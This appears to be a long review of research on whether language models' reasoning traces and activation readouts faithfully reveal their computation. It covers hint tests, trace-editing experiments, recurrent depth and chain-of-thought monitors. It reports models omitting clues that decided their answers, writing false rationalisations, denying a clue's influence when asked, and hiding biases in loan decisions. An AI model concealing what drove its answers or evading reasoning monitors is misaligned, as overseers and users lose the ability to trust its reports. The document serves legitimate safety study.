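NLA descriptions often contain plainly false statements about the text. The description of the carrot poem quoted an earlier line, "Here is a verse that's short and sweet", that did not exist. The description of a passage about Korean historical records named a source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that did not appear in the passage.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions were right more often about a text's general theme than about names or quotations, and that false details were usually related to the subject. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. The researchers therefore read the descriptions for themes and repetition and give little weight to any single statement. With more training, the reconstruction score rose but the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat.

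The researchers also tried using the reconstructor to check claims. If a claim reflects something in the activation, deleting it from the text should make the reconstruction worse. On average, deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but results for individual texts were so noisy that the researchers consider the method only a weak check on any one claim.

All of these checks concern the input text, which anyone can look up. Claims that the model "suspects a test" or "plans to use the cached answer" are about its reasoning, and researchers can only test those indirectly, for example with an attribution graph, as they did for the rigged tool. The error rate for claims about reasoning is unknown and could be higher or lower than the rate for claims about the text.

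### Whether good reconstruction makes a description true

Šekrst and Geld argue that the training objective rewards a description for identifying an activation, whether or not it explains the activation. A library's shelf mark lets a librarian find the right book without describing its plot. Similarly, a description might give the reconstructor enough clues to find the right activation but be wrong about what the activation does.

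*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested how much the score depends on individual claims. The test used 1,517 specific claims from descriptions produced by a publicly released NLA for Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model. Dingeto changed one claim at a time to a false alternative, ran the altered text through the reconstructor, and counted the claim as "grounded" if the reconstruction got noticeably worse. The descriptions as a whole scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, yet only about 2% of the specific claims were grounded. The score seems to come from the gist, since paraphrasing a description did little harm but masking its content words ruined the reconstruction.

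A claim can be true even if the reconstructor does not rely on it, so the 2% does not mean that 98% of the claims were false. The test is also insensitive. When Dingeto applied it to a topic he knew the activation contained, it detected the topic only 28% of the time, so he treats the 2% as a lower bound. Still, the result shows that a high reconstruction score is very weak evidence that a particular name or number is right. Using another method to extract information from the activations, Dingeto recovered specific facts only about a third as accurately as the gist. Many of the details are probably not in the activation, which would explain why the verbalizer makes them up.

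Dingeto found a different problem in small artificial models trained on fill-in-the-blank stories, where he knew the true content of every activation. In all five runs with standard training, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes. For example, the verbalizer might write "silver" whenever the story says "gold", and the reconstructor would learn to convert "silver" back. The pair would then score very well even though the statement was false. A reconstructor that had not trained with the verbalizer made little use of the coded words but still relied on the true ones.

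Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had looked for hidden codes in the Claude NLAs and found little sign of any. Rewording the descriptions, shuffling them or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly. This is good evidence against codes that depend on exact wording or word order, but weaker evidence against the kind Dingeto found, because translating "silver" into French keeps its meaning. Swapping in an independent reconstructor, as he did, would be a better test of the Claude NLAs, although codes that arise in toy models may not arise in large ones.

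Dingeto proposes changing the model under study instead of the verbalizer. During training, he adds small linear predictors that learn to recover chosen facts from the model's activations, which trains the model to keep those facts in an easily readable form. In the artificial stories, new verbalizers then produced correct statements of the chosen facts almost every time, and the codes disappeared. The results were more modest on Pythia-160M, a very small language model. An independent probe could read the chosen content reliably, but a new verbalizer produced correct statements of it only about 45% of the time. Developers must also decide in advance which facts they will want to check, and must train an existing model further, as Dingeto did with Pythia, before the method can help.

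Anthropic came closest to replying in November 2026 with *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026), which accepts that invented details make the descriptions hard to rely on. Near the end of training an NLA for Qwen3-8B, Bazzani and Mossing added a reward for claims that another model judged true and a penalty for those it judged false. The checkable claims became substantially more accurate, and the NLA got worse on only one of their other tests. When they applied the reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged.

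This makes the descriptions more trustworthy about the input text, but it only partly answers the objection, because the judge can check whether a passage mentions a Korean king but not what the model was doing with that information. Bazzani and Mossing also found some evidence that supports the critics. As training went on, the NLA got worse at revealing how the model solved mathematics problems, even while its reconstruction score kept improving.

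In one test, they showed Qwen3-8B thirty questions with the right option marked by a black square, followed by one with a wrong option marked. If the model got the last question wrong, they removed the mark and checked whether its answer changed. They then asked a judge to tell from the NLA's description whether the mark had misled the model. The judge's performance improved early in the NLA's training, but neither further training nor any of their changes to the method raised it again. They suggest that an activation may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances. If so, even a perfectly truthful description could leave out whether the answer would have been different without the mark, which is what an investigator most wants to know.

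NLA descriptions gave better results for background information. Qwen3-8B usually identified a writer's native language, a blogger's age or the period of a book more accurately from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself. This fits the finding that models represent more than they can report. A much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, did far better from the text alone, so the gap between what a model represents and what it reports may vary a good deal between models.

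### Comparing readouts with written reasoning

If internal states can be turned into words, we should be able to compare them with the reasoning a model writes. In October, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tried this with the Jacobian lens in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*. They divided each reasoning trace into five stages and compared the lens readouts at each stage with the written reasoning. The two followed more similar paths in faithful traces than in unfaithful ones, especially towards the end.

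Their detector, VERITAS, learns from pairs of traces that answer the same question, one labelled faithful and the other unfaithful, rather than making that comparison itself. At each layer and stage, Wang and colleagues calculated the average difference between the activations for faithful and unfaithful traces and found the words whose lens vectors best matched it. The words associated with faithful traces included "text", "provided", "statement" and "assess". For a new trace, the detector measures how strongly the activations point towards these words and how that changes along the way. A simple classifier then labels the trace.

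VERITAS was scored on balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on faithful traces and its accuracy on unfaithful ones, so guessing scores 0.5. Across five datasets, it averaged 0.749 with activations from Qwen3-4B, compared with 0.655 for the best competing method, and 0.737 with activations from Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.644. Language models that judged only the written text did worse still, but they were small, and a stronger judge might have narrowed the gap. The detector's scores ranged from about 0.62 on biomedical questions to 0.88 on traces in which the model had followed a misleading hint.

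These scores are useful but hard to interpret, because most of the activations did not come from the models that wrote the traces. The traces came from a range of models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose activations are not public. Wang and colleagues fed the finished traces to Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B and recorded those models' activations. The readouts can reveal patterns in the text that are hard to spot by eye, but not a calculation in a different model that left no sign in the text.

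The labels add to the doubt because they depend only on what the traces say. Four of the five datasets come from FaithCoT-Bench, whose experts judged faithfulness from the text alone. In the fifth, a trace counted as faithful if it acknowledged the hint. A detector could therefore do well on all five by learning what unfaithful reasoning tends to look like in writing. A more convincing test would record the activations of the model that wrote the trace, and would label the trace by changing a suspected cause and checking whether the answer changes. This is already possible with open models such as Llama-3.1-8B.

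## Whether the written reasoning does the work

The simplest way to find out whether an answer depends on a reasoning trace is to change the trace and see whether the answer changes. Researchers only need to be able to edit the text that the model reads back before answering, and don't need access to its activations. These experiments don't show whether the trace is complete, because a trace can determine the answer and still leave out something that shaped the trace itself, such as a remark by the user.

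### Four ways to interfere with a trace

Lanham, Chen and colleagues, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), set out four tests that later work has built on. Applied to the warfarin question, they would work like this:

- Early answering: the researcher cuts the trace short and asks for the answer at once. If the chatbot already advises against ibuprofen after "Warfarin slows clotting", the rest of the trace did not change its advice.
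- Adding mistakes: the researcher replaces one sentence with a false one, such as "Ibuprofen has no effect on bleeding", and lets the model write the rest of the trace from there. If the advice stays the same, the model may be ignoring what it wrote.
- Paraphrasing: the researcher rewords the start of the trace and lets the model continue. If answers get worse although the meaning is the same, the original wording may have carried information that a human reader can't see.
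- Filler: the researcher replaces the trace with rows of dots. If the dots help as much as the trace did, the benefit came from the extra computation that more tokens allow.

Lanham and colleagues ran the tests on a chat model with 175 billion weights, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions. For the first two tests, they measured how often the answer changed, averaged over the points where they cut the trace or inserted the mistake:

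score = average of (1 − share of answers that stayed the same)

A score of 0 means that the answer never changed. Four of the eight sets show the range:

| Questions | Early answering | Adding mistakes | Accuracy without a trace | Accuracy with a trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| Logic from a civil service exam | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
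| Easy school science | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The logic questions were an exception, because the trace changed many answers but hardly improved accuracy. It evidently replaced right answers with wrong ones about as often as it corrected wrong ones. Accuracy gains are therefore a poor measure of how much a model depends on its trace.

Replacing the traces with dots did not improve the answers on any set and made them slightly worse on some, perhaps because the model had never trained on such text. Paraphrased traces worked about as well as the originals. For this model, then, the benefit seems to have come from the content of the traces. Lanham and colleagues also found that larger models depended less on their traces on most tasks, and that models depended less on them for easier addition problems. They suggested that a model relies on its trace when it can't do the task without one.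 But the traces in the study averaged only four sentences and came from a model that had not trained to reason at length.

### Easy and hard tasks

In September 2026, Jia and Mu tested that suggestion in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*. A model's written reasoning is load-bearing if the answer depends on it and decorative if it doesn't. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps, altered one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue from there. They did not ask for the answer in a separate turn, because the model could then have solved the question from scratch.

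Suppose a problem mentions 3 boxes of 4 pens, and the researchers change the 3 to a 7 in the model's written reasoning. The model may ignore the change and answer 12, point out that the problem says 3, or use the 7 and answer 28. With Gemma-2-9B, a small open model, the share of inserted errors that led to a wrong answer rose with difficulty, from 3.9% on school mathematics to 22.3% on exam questions and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning puzzles.

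These three figures aren't quite comparable, because Jia and Mu had altered numbers in the school mathematics and statements in the other two sets. They therefore tested the missing combinations. False statements in school mathematics carried through 6.5% of the time, while wrong numbers in hard multistep arithmetic carried through 64.5% of the time. In a statistical model of all 28,584 continuations, difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the variation the model explained, and the type of error for 0.8%.

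That split understates how much the type of error matters. Jia and Mu ranked multistep arithmetic as its own difficulty level, and on those problems false statements carried through only 18.6% of the time, while wrong numbers did so more than three times as often. It is better to compare exam subjects that share a format and the same kinds of error, which Jia and Mu consider the cleanest comparison. Across those subjects, the rate ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts.

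The automatic labels also exaggerated the rise. Two people who checked a random sample found the same order across the three tasks, but put the rates at 0% for school mathematics, 15% for exam questions and 24% for the puzzles, compared with 44% for the puzzles under automatic labelling.

Llama-3.1-8B showed the same order with higher rates. A small version of DeepSeek-R1, trained specifically on reasoning, did not show this pattern. Errors carried through in only 5.1% of cases on school mathematics, 2.7% on exam questions and 16.8% on the puzzles. The model may have been better at catching errors, which would mean that it was relying on its trace rather than ignoring it. The experiment can't settle this because the results depended on how the researchers worded the instructions for an AI judge. Among continuations where the error did not carry through, the judge labelled between 4% and 89%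 as silently ignoring it.

There is another reason an ignored error is weak evidence that the written reasoning didn't affect the answer. If researchers alter a step three quarters of the way through, the model can still use the correct steps before it. The test is therefore more reliable for showing that the written reasoning affects the answer than for showing that it has no effect.

Jia and Mu see a dilemma for anyone who monitors reasoning traces. On easy tasks the trace may have no bearing on the answer, and on hard ones the model may act on a bad step before anyone can intervene. This is a serious problem for software that has to stop an AI agent mid-task, but it matters less to someone deciding whether to accept an answer, who can read the whole trace first. If the answer depends on the trace, a wrong step is a good reason to doubt the answer.

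### When the answer is already fixed

If a trace doesn't determine the answer, something else must have done so earlier. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for the point at which the answer is determined in two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. At many points along each trace, they predicted the model's final choice among four options in three ways. First, they used a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's activations. Second, they cut the trace short and forced the model to answer. Third, they had a separate language model read the trace so far and report which option, if any, the trace had settled on.

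On exam questions that mostly require recall, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the beginning, while the reader of the text reached similar accuracy much later. On graduate-level science questions, all three started near chance and improved together. The researchers measured this as the difference between how fast the probe's and the reader's accuracy rose over the trace. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the exam questions and 0.012 on the science questions. For GPT-OSS, the two figures were closer, at 0.435 and 0.227.

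Boppana and colleagues call traces "performative" when the model settles on its answer early. The word goes slightly beyond the evidence, because a model could lean strongly towards an answer from the start and still use the trace to check it. But on the exam questions, stopping the model once the probe predicted its answer with high confidence cut the text by up to 80% with similar accuracy, so most of that checking evidently changed nothing. On the science questions, they could cut only 30%.

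Model size had a similar effect to task difficulty. On the same exam questions, a probe could predict the full DeepSeek-R1's answer early in the trace, but its accuracy for a version with 1.5 billion weights stayed low until the second half. Phrases such as "wait, let me reconsider" appeared almost only in traces where the probe's confidence also shifted sharply, which suggests that the model was uncertain about the question. The phrases don't show exactly when its answer changed, because the evidence was mixed on whether the shift came at the same point as the phrase.

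A probe may pick up a leaning that doesn't affect the final choice. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) tested for this by changing the leaning. They studied whether a model would call a tool, such as a web search, and found that a simple probe could often predict the decision before the model had written any of its trace. When they pushed the activations along the direction the probe had found, the decision flipped in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test. The trace then often justified the new decision instead of resisting it, so a reader would have found reasons for a choice that the researchers had caused.

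### The trace as a working tool

METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* that a reasoning trace should be seen as a scratchpad that helps the model with long or complicated work, rather than as the complete record people expect. If so, a trace should be most informative when the model can't do the work without it.

METR tested this by giving models mathematics problems they could not solve, along with clues that gave away the answer. The 131 clues ranged from a plain statement of the answer to small puzzles. One was an email exchange in which the reader had to solve a brainteaser about a donkey eating pasta and add 4 to get 15. METR measured how well each model could work out each clue without writing anything, and kept only the clues that the model used reliably.

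In 21,272 traces, the clue was too hard for the model to use without writing out its reasoning. METR found only three of these that plausibly neither showed the main steps of working out the clue nor acknowledged using one. This standard is more lenient than requiring a trace to mention the clue, since a trace that did the clue's calculation but attributed the numbers to a dream would pass. The models did not reliably mention the clue, even when it was complex.

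METR also gave the traces to another model, OpenAI's o3, without showing it the clues. o3 correctly identified 99.3% of the cases in which the original model had used a clue and 96.2% of the cases in which it had not. However, the conditions were favourable. METR used an unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues. One group also contained problems the model could not solve, while the other contained problems it sometimes could, so the difficulty of a problem may have helped o3 to guess.

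Researchers at Anthropic had found that reasoning models disclosed hints less often on harder questions. This seems to contradict METR's result, but Anthropic's researchers made the questions harder and kept the hints easy to use, while METR made the clues harder to use. A model may need to write out its reasoning to solve a difficult problem but not to copy an answer from a hint.

METR's argument therefore holds for influences that are themselves complicated. If the warfarin user took four other medicines and the chatbot had to work out how they all interact, the trace would probably show much of that work. But the trace might never mention a friend's remark that changed the answer, however hard the rest of the question was. The argument also depends on what a model can work out without writing, which has been changing quickly.

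### Recurrent depth

A model's layers limit how much it can compute before it has to write a token. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, calls this limit the model's depth. Recurrent depth raises the limit by feeding the output of a block of layers back into the same block, so those layers run more than once for each token and the model writes nothing between rounds.

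depth = layers before the block + (layers in the block × rounds) + layers after it

A model with 10 layers before the block, 20 in it and 10 after it has a depth of 40 if the block runs once. Running the block three times gives a depth of 10 + (20 × 3) + 10 = 80, with no additional weights. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...* (Kahn, 2026) cites studies in which such models matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power.

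A model that repeats a block of computation between tokens can still write out its reasoning, as Astra does, so Kahn's description of the final answer as the only readable output is misleading. The risk is that a step that once had to appear in the written reasoning can now happen inside the block.

The reports about Astra began on September 1, 2026, with The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns*. OpenAI's public statements have been less specific. Kahn reports that several OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of the technique to keep the reasoning legible. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote on X that the depth of its current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions "any architectural changes" in its discussion of the model's control over its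 trace, but does not name one there. Sebastian Raschka, an independent researcher, still treated the looped design as a rumor after the release.

If Pachocki's figure is right, Astra's depth is not a radical departure. But it matters whether the figure covers one token or the whole answer. In an ordinary model, a result from the last layers can reach the first layers only through a token the model has written. Some looped designs let the early rounds for one token use results from the late rounds for the previous token. Hidden steps can then continue from token to token for as long as the model keeps writing, regardless of what it writes.

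Some critics worried more about the precedent than about Astra itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Pachocki that even if OpenAI went no further, others might.

### Doing more without writing

Whatever its design, Astra can do much more without written reasoning than earlier models could. OpenAI reports in its system card that this holds even for tasks that demand an immediate number, where the model can't work through the problem in its answer. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task Astra can manage without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold. OpenAI has no current plans to let users turn reasoning off, but the ability still matters when reasoning is on, because Astra writes shorter traces than its predecessor, sometimes nearly empty ones, and they often leave out information a monitor needs.

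This fits METR's view that a model uses its trace as a tool, since a model that needs the tool less should use it less. In OpenAI's tests, the gap between Astra and its predecessor mostly narrowed when the traces were longer. An exception was a set of health questions in which a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in even its longer traces looked independent of that opinion. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide necessary reasoning inside unrelated text, which the paraphrase test was meant to detect. Tasks that still require written working should therefore leave some readable evidence.

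OpenAI's explanations of the decline don't fully agree. Pachocki wrote on X that monitoring might become harder "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* reports that Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI researcher, attributed the decline to the models' growing intelligence instead. Pachocki's essay *An Alien Mind* (2026) lists better pretraining (the first stage of learning, from huge quantities of text) as one of several causes. But OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) found that better pretraining and some architectural changes both improve reasoning that leaves no written trace. This makes it hard to rule out architecture altogether, though it doesn't prove that Astra's design caused its decline.

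Better pretraining may be the larger problem because every developer pursues it. Developers measure it with perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) compiles evidence that models with lower perplexity are consistently better at working without a trace. If that pattern holds, traces will stop contributing to the answer on harder and harder tasks, even if nobody uses recurrent depth.

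Developers can partly counter this. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one that reasons briefly and is easier to monitor, though it requires more computation. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) instead reward a model for writing traces that carry more information about its output. Monitoring improved in three models whose traces had become less informative, and in other models the training made the trace more relevant to the final answer. But a trace can predict an answer without producing it, so rewarding information alone could also encourage better rationalisations. Inserting errors into the traces before and after training would help show whether the answers had come to depend on the traces.

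## Whether the written reasoning names what decided the answer

The tests in the previous section can't detect an influence that shapes the trace itself. A friend's remark might lead the chatbot to write that an occasional ibuprofen does no harm, and that sentence might lead it to answer yes. Deleting the sentence would then change the answer, but the user wouldn't learn that the remark had prompted the sentence. To detect such omissions, researchers plant an influence and check whether the trace mentions it.

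### How a hint test works

The planted influence is a clue, or hint, such as a line saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. A typical hint test has four steps:

1. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask again, adding a clue that points to a different option.
3. They keep the cases in which the model switches to that option, because the clue probably changed those answers.
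4. They count how many of the traces in those cases mention the clue, usually with another model as the judge.

In an example with invented numbers, a model answers 1,000 questions with four options each. When researchers add a clue suggesting one of the options, 200 answers switch to that option. The written reasoning mentions the clue in 54 of those 200 cases, so the raw disclosure rate is 54 / 200, or 27%.

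Some of the 200 answers may have switched by chance, since a model often answers the same question differently on a second try. To estimate how many, the researchers look at switches to the two options that the model had not chosen at first and the clue did not suggest. If there are 40 of those, chance accounts for about 20 switches per option, and so for about 20 of the 200:

disclosure rate = mentions / (switches to the clue − chance switches) = 54 / (200 − 20) = 30%

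This correction assumes that chance switches spread evenly over the options, which isn't true when the clue is correct, because a model that got a question wrong may well get it right the second time without the clue. *CRoS* (2026) avoids the problem by using only wrong clues and only questions that the model answers correctly without them. The questions are also open-ended, so the model is unlikely to guess the suggested answer.

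The test goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), by Turpin, Michael and colleagues. They showed that a feature of the prompt, such as a suggested answer, could change a model's answer while its written explanation gave other reasons.

### Reasoning models

In 2025 Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic ran the test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. Both models wrote a trace before they answered. The clues included a professor's opinion and fake metadata containing the answer. When a clue had changed the answer, Claude mentioned it 25% of the time on average and R1 39%. In one group of clues, the prompt told the model that it had gained unauthorised access to the answer and could decide whether to use it. Claude disclosed the clues in this group 41% of the time and R1 19%.

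The traces that left out the clue were substantially longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Models also disclosed the clues less often on harder questions, although the clues stayed easy to use, as the previous section explained.

Chen and colleagues expected that a model that made more use of its written reasoning would also disclose more often what decided its answer. They trained an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on difficult mathematics and coding problems, rewarding it for correct answers. Disclosure at first rose by 63% from its starting level on general exam questions and by 41% on graduate-level science questions. It then levelled off, and much more training did not raise it above 28% on the first set or 20% on the second.

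In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing the wrong answers that the clues pointed to. The models learned to do this in over 99% of cases, but in most of the test scenarios they mentioned the clue less than 2% of the time. Anthropic describes a medical question about which of four things raises the risk of cancer, with a clue pointing to fish. The model writes a long argument for fish without mentioning the clue. This is worse than an omission, because the trace gives medical reasons for an answer the model chose because training had rewarded following the clue. Claude 3.5 Haiku did something similar when it worked backwards from the user's answer to get a cosine value. However, the training rewarded only the final choice, so it did nothing to encourage the models to mention the clue.

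Anthropic also points out that none of these questions were hard enough to require written reasoning. The results are therefore compatible with METR's finding that models do write out how they use a clue when it is too complicated to use otherwise.

### Asking the model afterwards

If a model's reasoning leaves out a clue, a user might ask about it. Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, tested this with 11 models in 9,154 trials, using clues that all pointed to wrong answers. When told only to think step by step, the models mentioned the clue in 20.7% of trials (2.0% for GPT-5.2 and 48.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5). When Mehta then asked whether they had noticed any clues and whether the clues had influenced their reasoning, the models confirmed noticing them in 99.4% of trials. Mehta concludes that models see the clues and choose not to report them.

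The data don't support that conclusion, partly because the 20.7% covers all trials, including those in which the model ignored the clue. In one such trial, a tag marked "General Development Plan" as the verified meaning of GDP. Claude Sonnet 4.5 explained that GDP stands for gross domestic product and never mentioned the tag. The tag hadn't decided the answer, so the explanation left out nothing important.

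In 382 trials of the main experiment, the model gave the clue's answer without mentioning the clue. By Mehta's count, it admitted the clue afterwards in 65 of these trials and denied it in 317. These counts are hard to reconcile with the 99.4% unless models often confirmed that they had noticed a clue but denied that it had influenced them. If so, asking usually failed in the cases where the user most needed an honest answer.

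Even a "yes" is weak evidence about how the model reached its answer. The clue was still in the conversation when Mehta asked about it, so the model could have found it then even if it had not affected the answer. Gurnee and colleagues saw something similar when a question about line length led the model to represent a number in a form it could report, which it had not needed to break the lines. Mehta accepts that the question may have prompted some of the confirmations.

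When Mehta told the models to check for hints before answering, they reported hints in 68.2% of trials that contained none. In a separate comparison, the same instruction lowered accuracy from 43.6% to 27.7% and raised the share of answers that followed the misleading hint from 29.5% to 53.2%. Telling the models that someone was monitoring their reasoning did not significantly change how often they mentioned hints.

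The study also used keywords to detect mentions, and the list included phrases as common as "note that". Nobody checked the results by hand.

### What counts as mentioning a clue

The choice of judge matters a great deal. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, collected 10,276 cases in which a wrong clue had changed a model's answer, and judged the same traces in three ways. The first was a keyword search. The second passed any trace that the search had missed to a panel of three language models. The third asked Claude Sonnet 4 whether the clue had served as a reason for the answer, so a passing mention was not enough. These are the shares of traces that passed each test:

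| Model | Keyword search | Keyword search and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5% | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.6% | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 66.5% | 71.9% | 81.0% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 26.5% | 37.1% | 39.7% |
| All 12 models | 74.4% | 82.6% | 69.7% |

Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 models under the second method and seventh under the third, while OLMo-3.1-32B moves from ninth to third. Much of the disagreement between the two methods involves clues that state the user's opinion. A model might write in its trace that the user favours B and then argue for B on other grounds. The search and panel passed 97.3% of traces with this kind of clue, and Claude Sonnet 4 passed 53.9%. In 883 cases only the search and panel passed the trace, and in 2 cases only Claude Sonnet 4 did.

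The bare mention of the opinion is useful to someone who only wants a warning that it may have influenced the answer, but it doesn't show that the answer would have been different without it.

All three of Young's figures for DeepSeek-R1 are far above Anthropic's 39%. The prompts, the version of the model and the judging all differed, so it isn't clear how much each contributed to the gap. Readers can therefore learn little about a model from one study's rate unless they also know how disclosure was judged. But even by the most lenient judging method, when a clue had changed the answer, the reasoning failed to disclose it in 17% of cases.

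### Clues that arrive through a tool

Most hint tests put the clue in the user's message, but chatbots now also read emails, files and web pages, which can influence an answer just as well. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, August 2026) tested whether models' disclosure of a clue depends on its source. It used 15 models whose weights anyone can download, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6.

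One scenario concerned a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The prompt either summarized the user's political views briefly or included raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer them. The researchers put the same text either in the user's message or in a tool result they had written in advance. They counted a trace as disclosing the influence only if it contained a stated decision to tailor the answer to the user's preference.

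All 15 models disclosed less often when the evidence came through the tool than when it came in the user's message, with gaps ranging from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. All 15 also disclosed less often when they had to infer the preference.

Gema and colleagues also report how often an answer follows the preference silently, as a share of all answers:

silent following = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − disclosure rate)

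In a hypothetical case where half of the answers follow the preference and 40% of those disclose it, the share that follow it silently is 0.5 × (1 − 0.4), or 30% of all answers. This figure is more useful to a user than the disclosure rate alone, because a model that almost never follows such evidence does little harm by not mentioning it. Every model followed the preference silently more often when the evidence came through the tool. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed this gap by at most 7 points.

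A second judge, from a different company, gave higher disclosure rates for every model but found the same main pattern, so the comparisons are more reliable than the rates. Chance may still affect both. The researchers kept only cases in which the model took no firm position without the evidence, but each question had just two sides, so some answers must have landed on the preferred side by luck. In those cases, there was no decision to disclose in the trace. If evidence from a tool influences models less than a user's message does, luck would account for more of the matching answers in the tool cases and for part of the gap in disclosure.

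Even so, the result is a problem for anyone trying to work out where an answer came from. A warfarin user knows what they typed about a friend, but may not know that the chatbot has just read the same story in an old email. The trace is less likely to mention the story's influence when the story came from the email.

Companies often show outsiders only a summary of a leading closed model's reasoning trace, so the best evidence about these models comes from their developers. For example, in a set of health questions from OpenAI, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the model's stated reasons showed no sign of its influence.

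### Contradictory answers without planted clues

Critics could call hint tests artificial because users rarely paste an answer key into their questions. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for undisclosed influences in ordinary factual questions. They asked each question in two forms, such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?". One answer has to be yes and the other no. If a model keeps answering yes to both, or no to both, the form of the question may be influencing its answers, and the traces don't mention it.

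Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, was asked whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and answered no. When it was asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, its reasoning was that the comparison meant little for places on different continents, and it answered no again. It answered no to the first question in 198 of 200 attempts and to the second in 126 of 200.

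Arcuschin and colleagues collected ten answers to each form of 4,834 such pairs. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two forms differed by at least 50 percentage points, for example with 9 of 10 answers right on one form and 3 of 10 on the other.
- Its answers to that whole group of questions leaned towards yes or towards no by at least 5 points.
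- The lean favoured the wrong answer to the form that the model usually got wrong.

GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, at 13.49% of pairs. Claude 3.5 Haiku had 7.42% and DeepSeek R1 had 0.37%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short reasoning allowance had the lowest rate, at 0.04%, or two pairs.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet also disclosed only 25% of the clues in Anthropic's test. The two results are compatible because the rates have different denominators. Arcuschin and colleagues' rate is a share of all question pairs, most of which a strong model gets right. The rate in a hint test is a share of only the answers that a clue changed. Hidden influences may rarely change a model's answers, and the model may still fail to mention most of those that do.

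Faulty recall could explain some of the contradictions. Reversing a question may lead a model to recall different facts, in which case its trace could accurately describe reasoning from a bad memory. In about half of a typical model's unfaithful pairs (a median of 52%), the traces contained inconsistent facts, such as two release dates for the same film, but used the same kind of argument. Faulty recall could explain these pairs, although Arcuschin and colleagues think the pattern suggests that the model selects facts to fit its answer. It can't explain the median of 18% in which the facts stayed the same and only the argument changed, as with the salt flat. The clearest evidence therefore covers a minority of a small number of pairs. Ambiguous wording also affected the rates, which ran from 3.2% to 19.6% before the researchers improved their filter for it.

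The same study found a different kind of unfaithful trace in hard math problems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning, had to find every whole number n for which a certain equation has solutions. It tried one example for n = 2, which failed, and then wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" had ruled out every n from 2 upwards. The answer was right, but the trace contained no such examination.

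Influences missing from the written reasoning also affect decisions about people. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, had seven models decide on job applicants, loans and university admissions. A language model suggested attributes that might matter, and the researchers compared decisions on pairs of applications that differed in one attribute. In one pair, a sentence about the applicant's religion turned Claude Sonnet 4's rejection into an approval. The financial details were identical, but the reasoning for the rejection treated the debt as insurmountable, while the reasoning for the approval treated it as outweighed by good credit.

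Across 2,500 applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped between versions of an application. That figure probably understates how often the model mentioned religion when it affected the decision. The models decided on each version only once, so some decisions will have flipped by chance, with no influence of religion to report. The effect is also too small to have decided most individual applications. But a bank would want to know about it, and nobody could have found it by reading one applicant's trace.

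### Omission and falsehood

Zaman and Srivastava object that a hint test treats an incomplete trace as an unfaithful one. In their tests on three small models, when a hint had changed the answer, at least 80% of the traces counted as unfaithful because they did not mention the hint. Replacing each of these traces with three dots changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, so a trace that left out the hint could still affect the answer.

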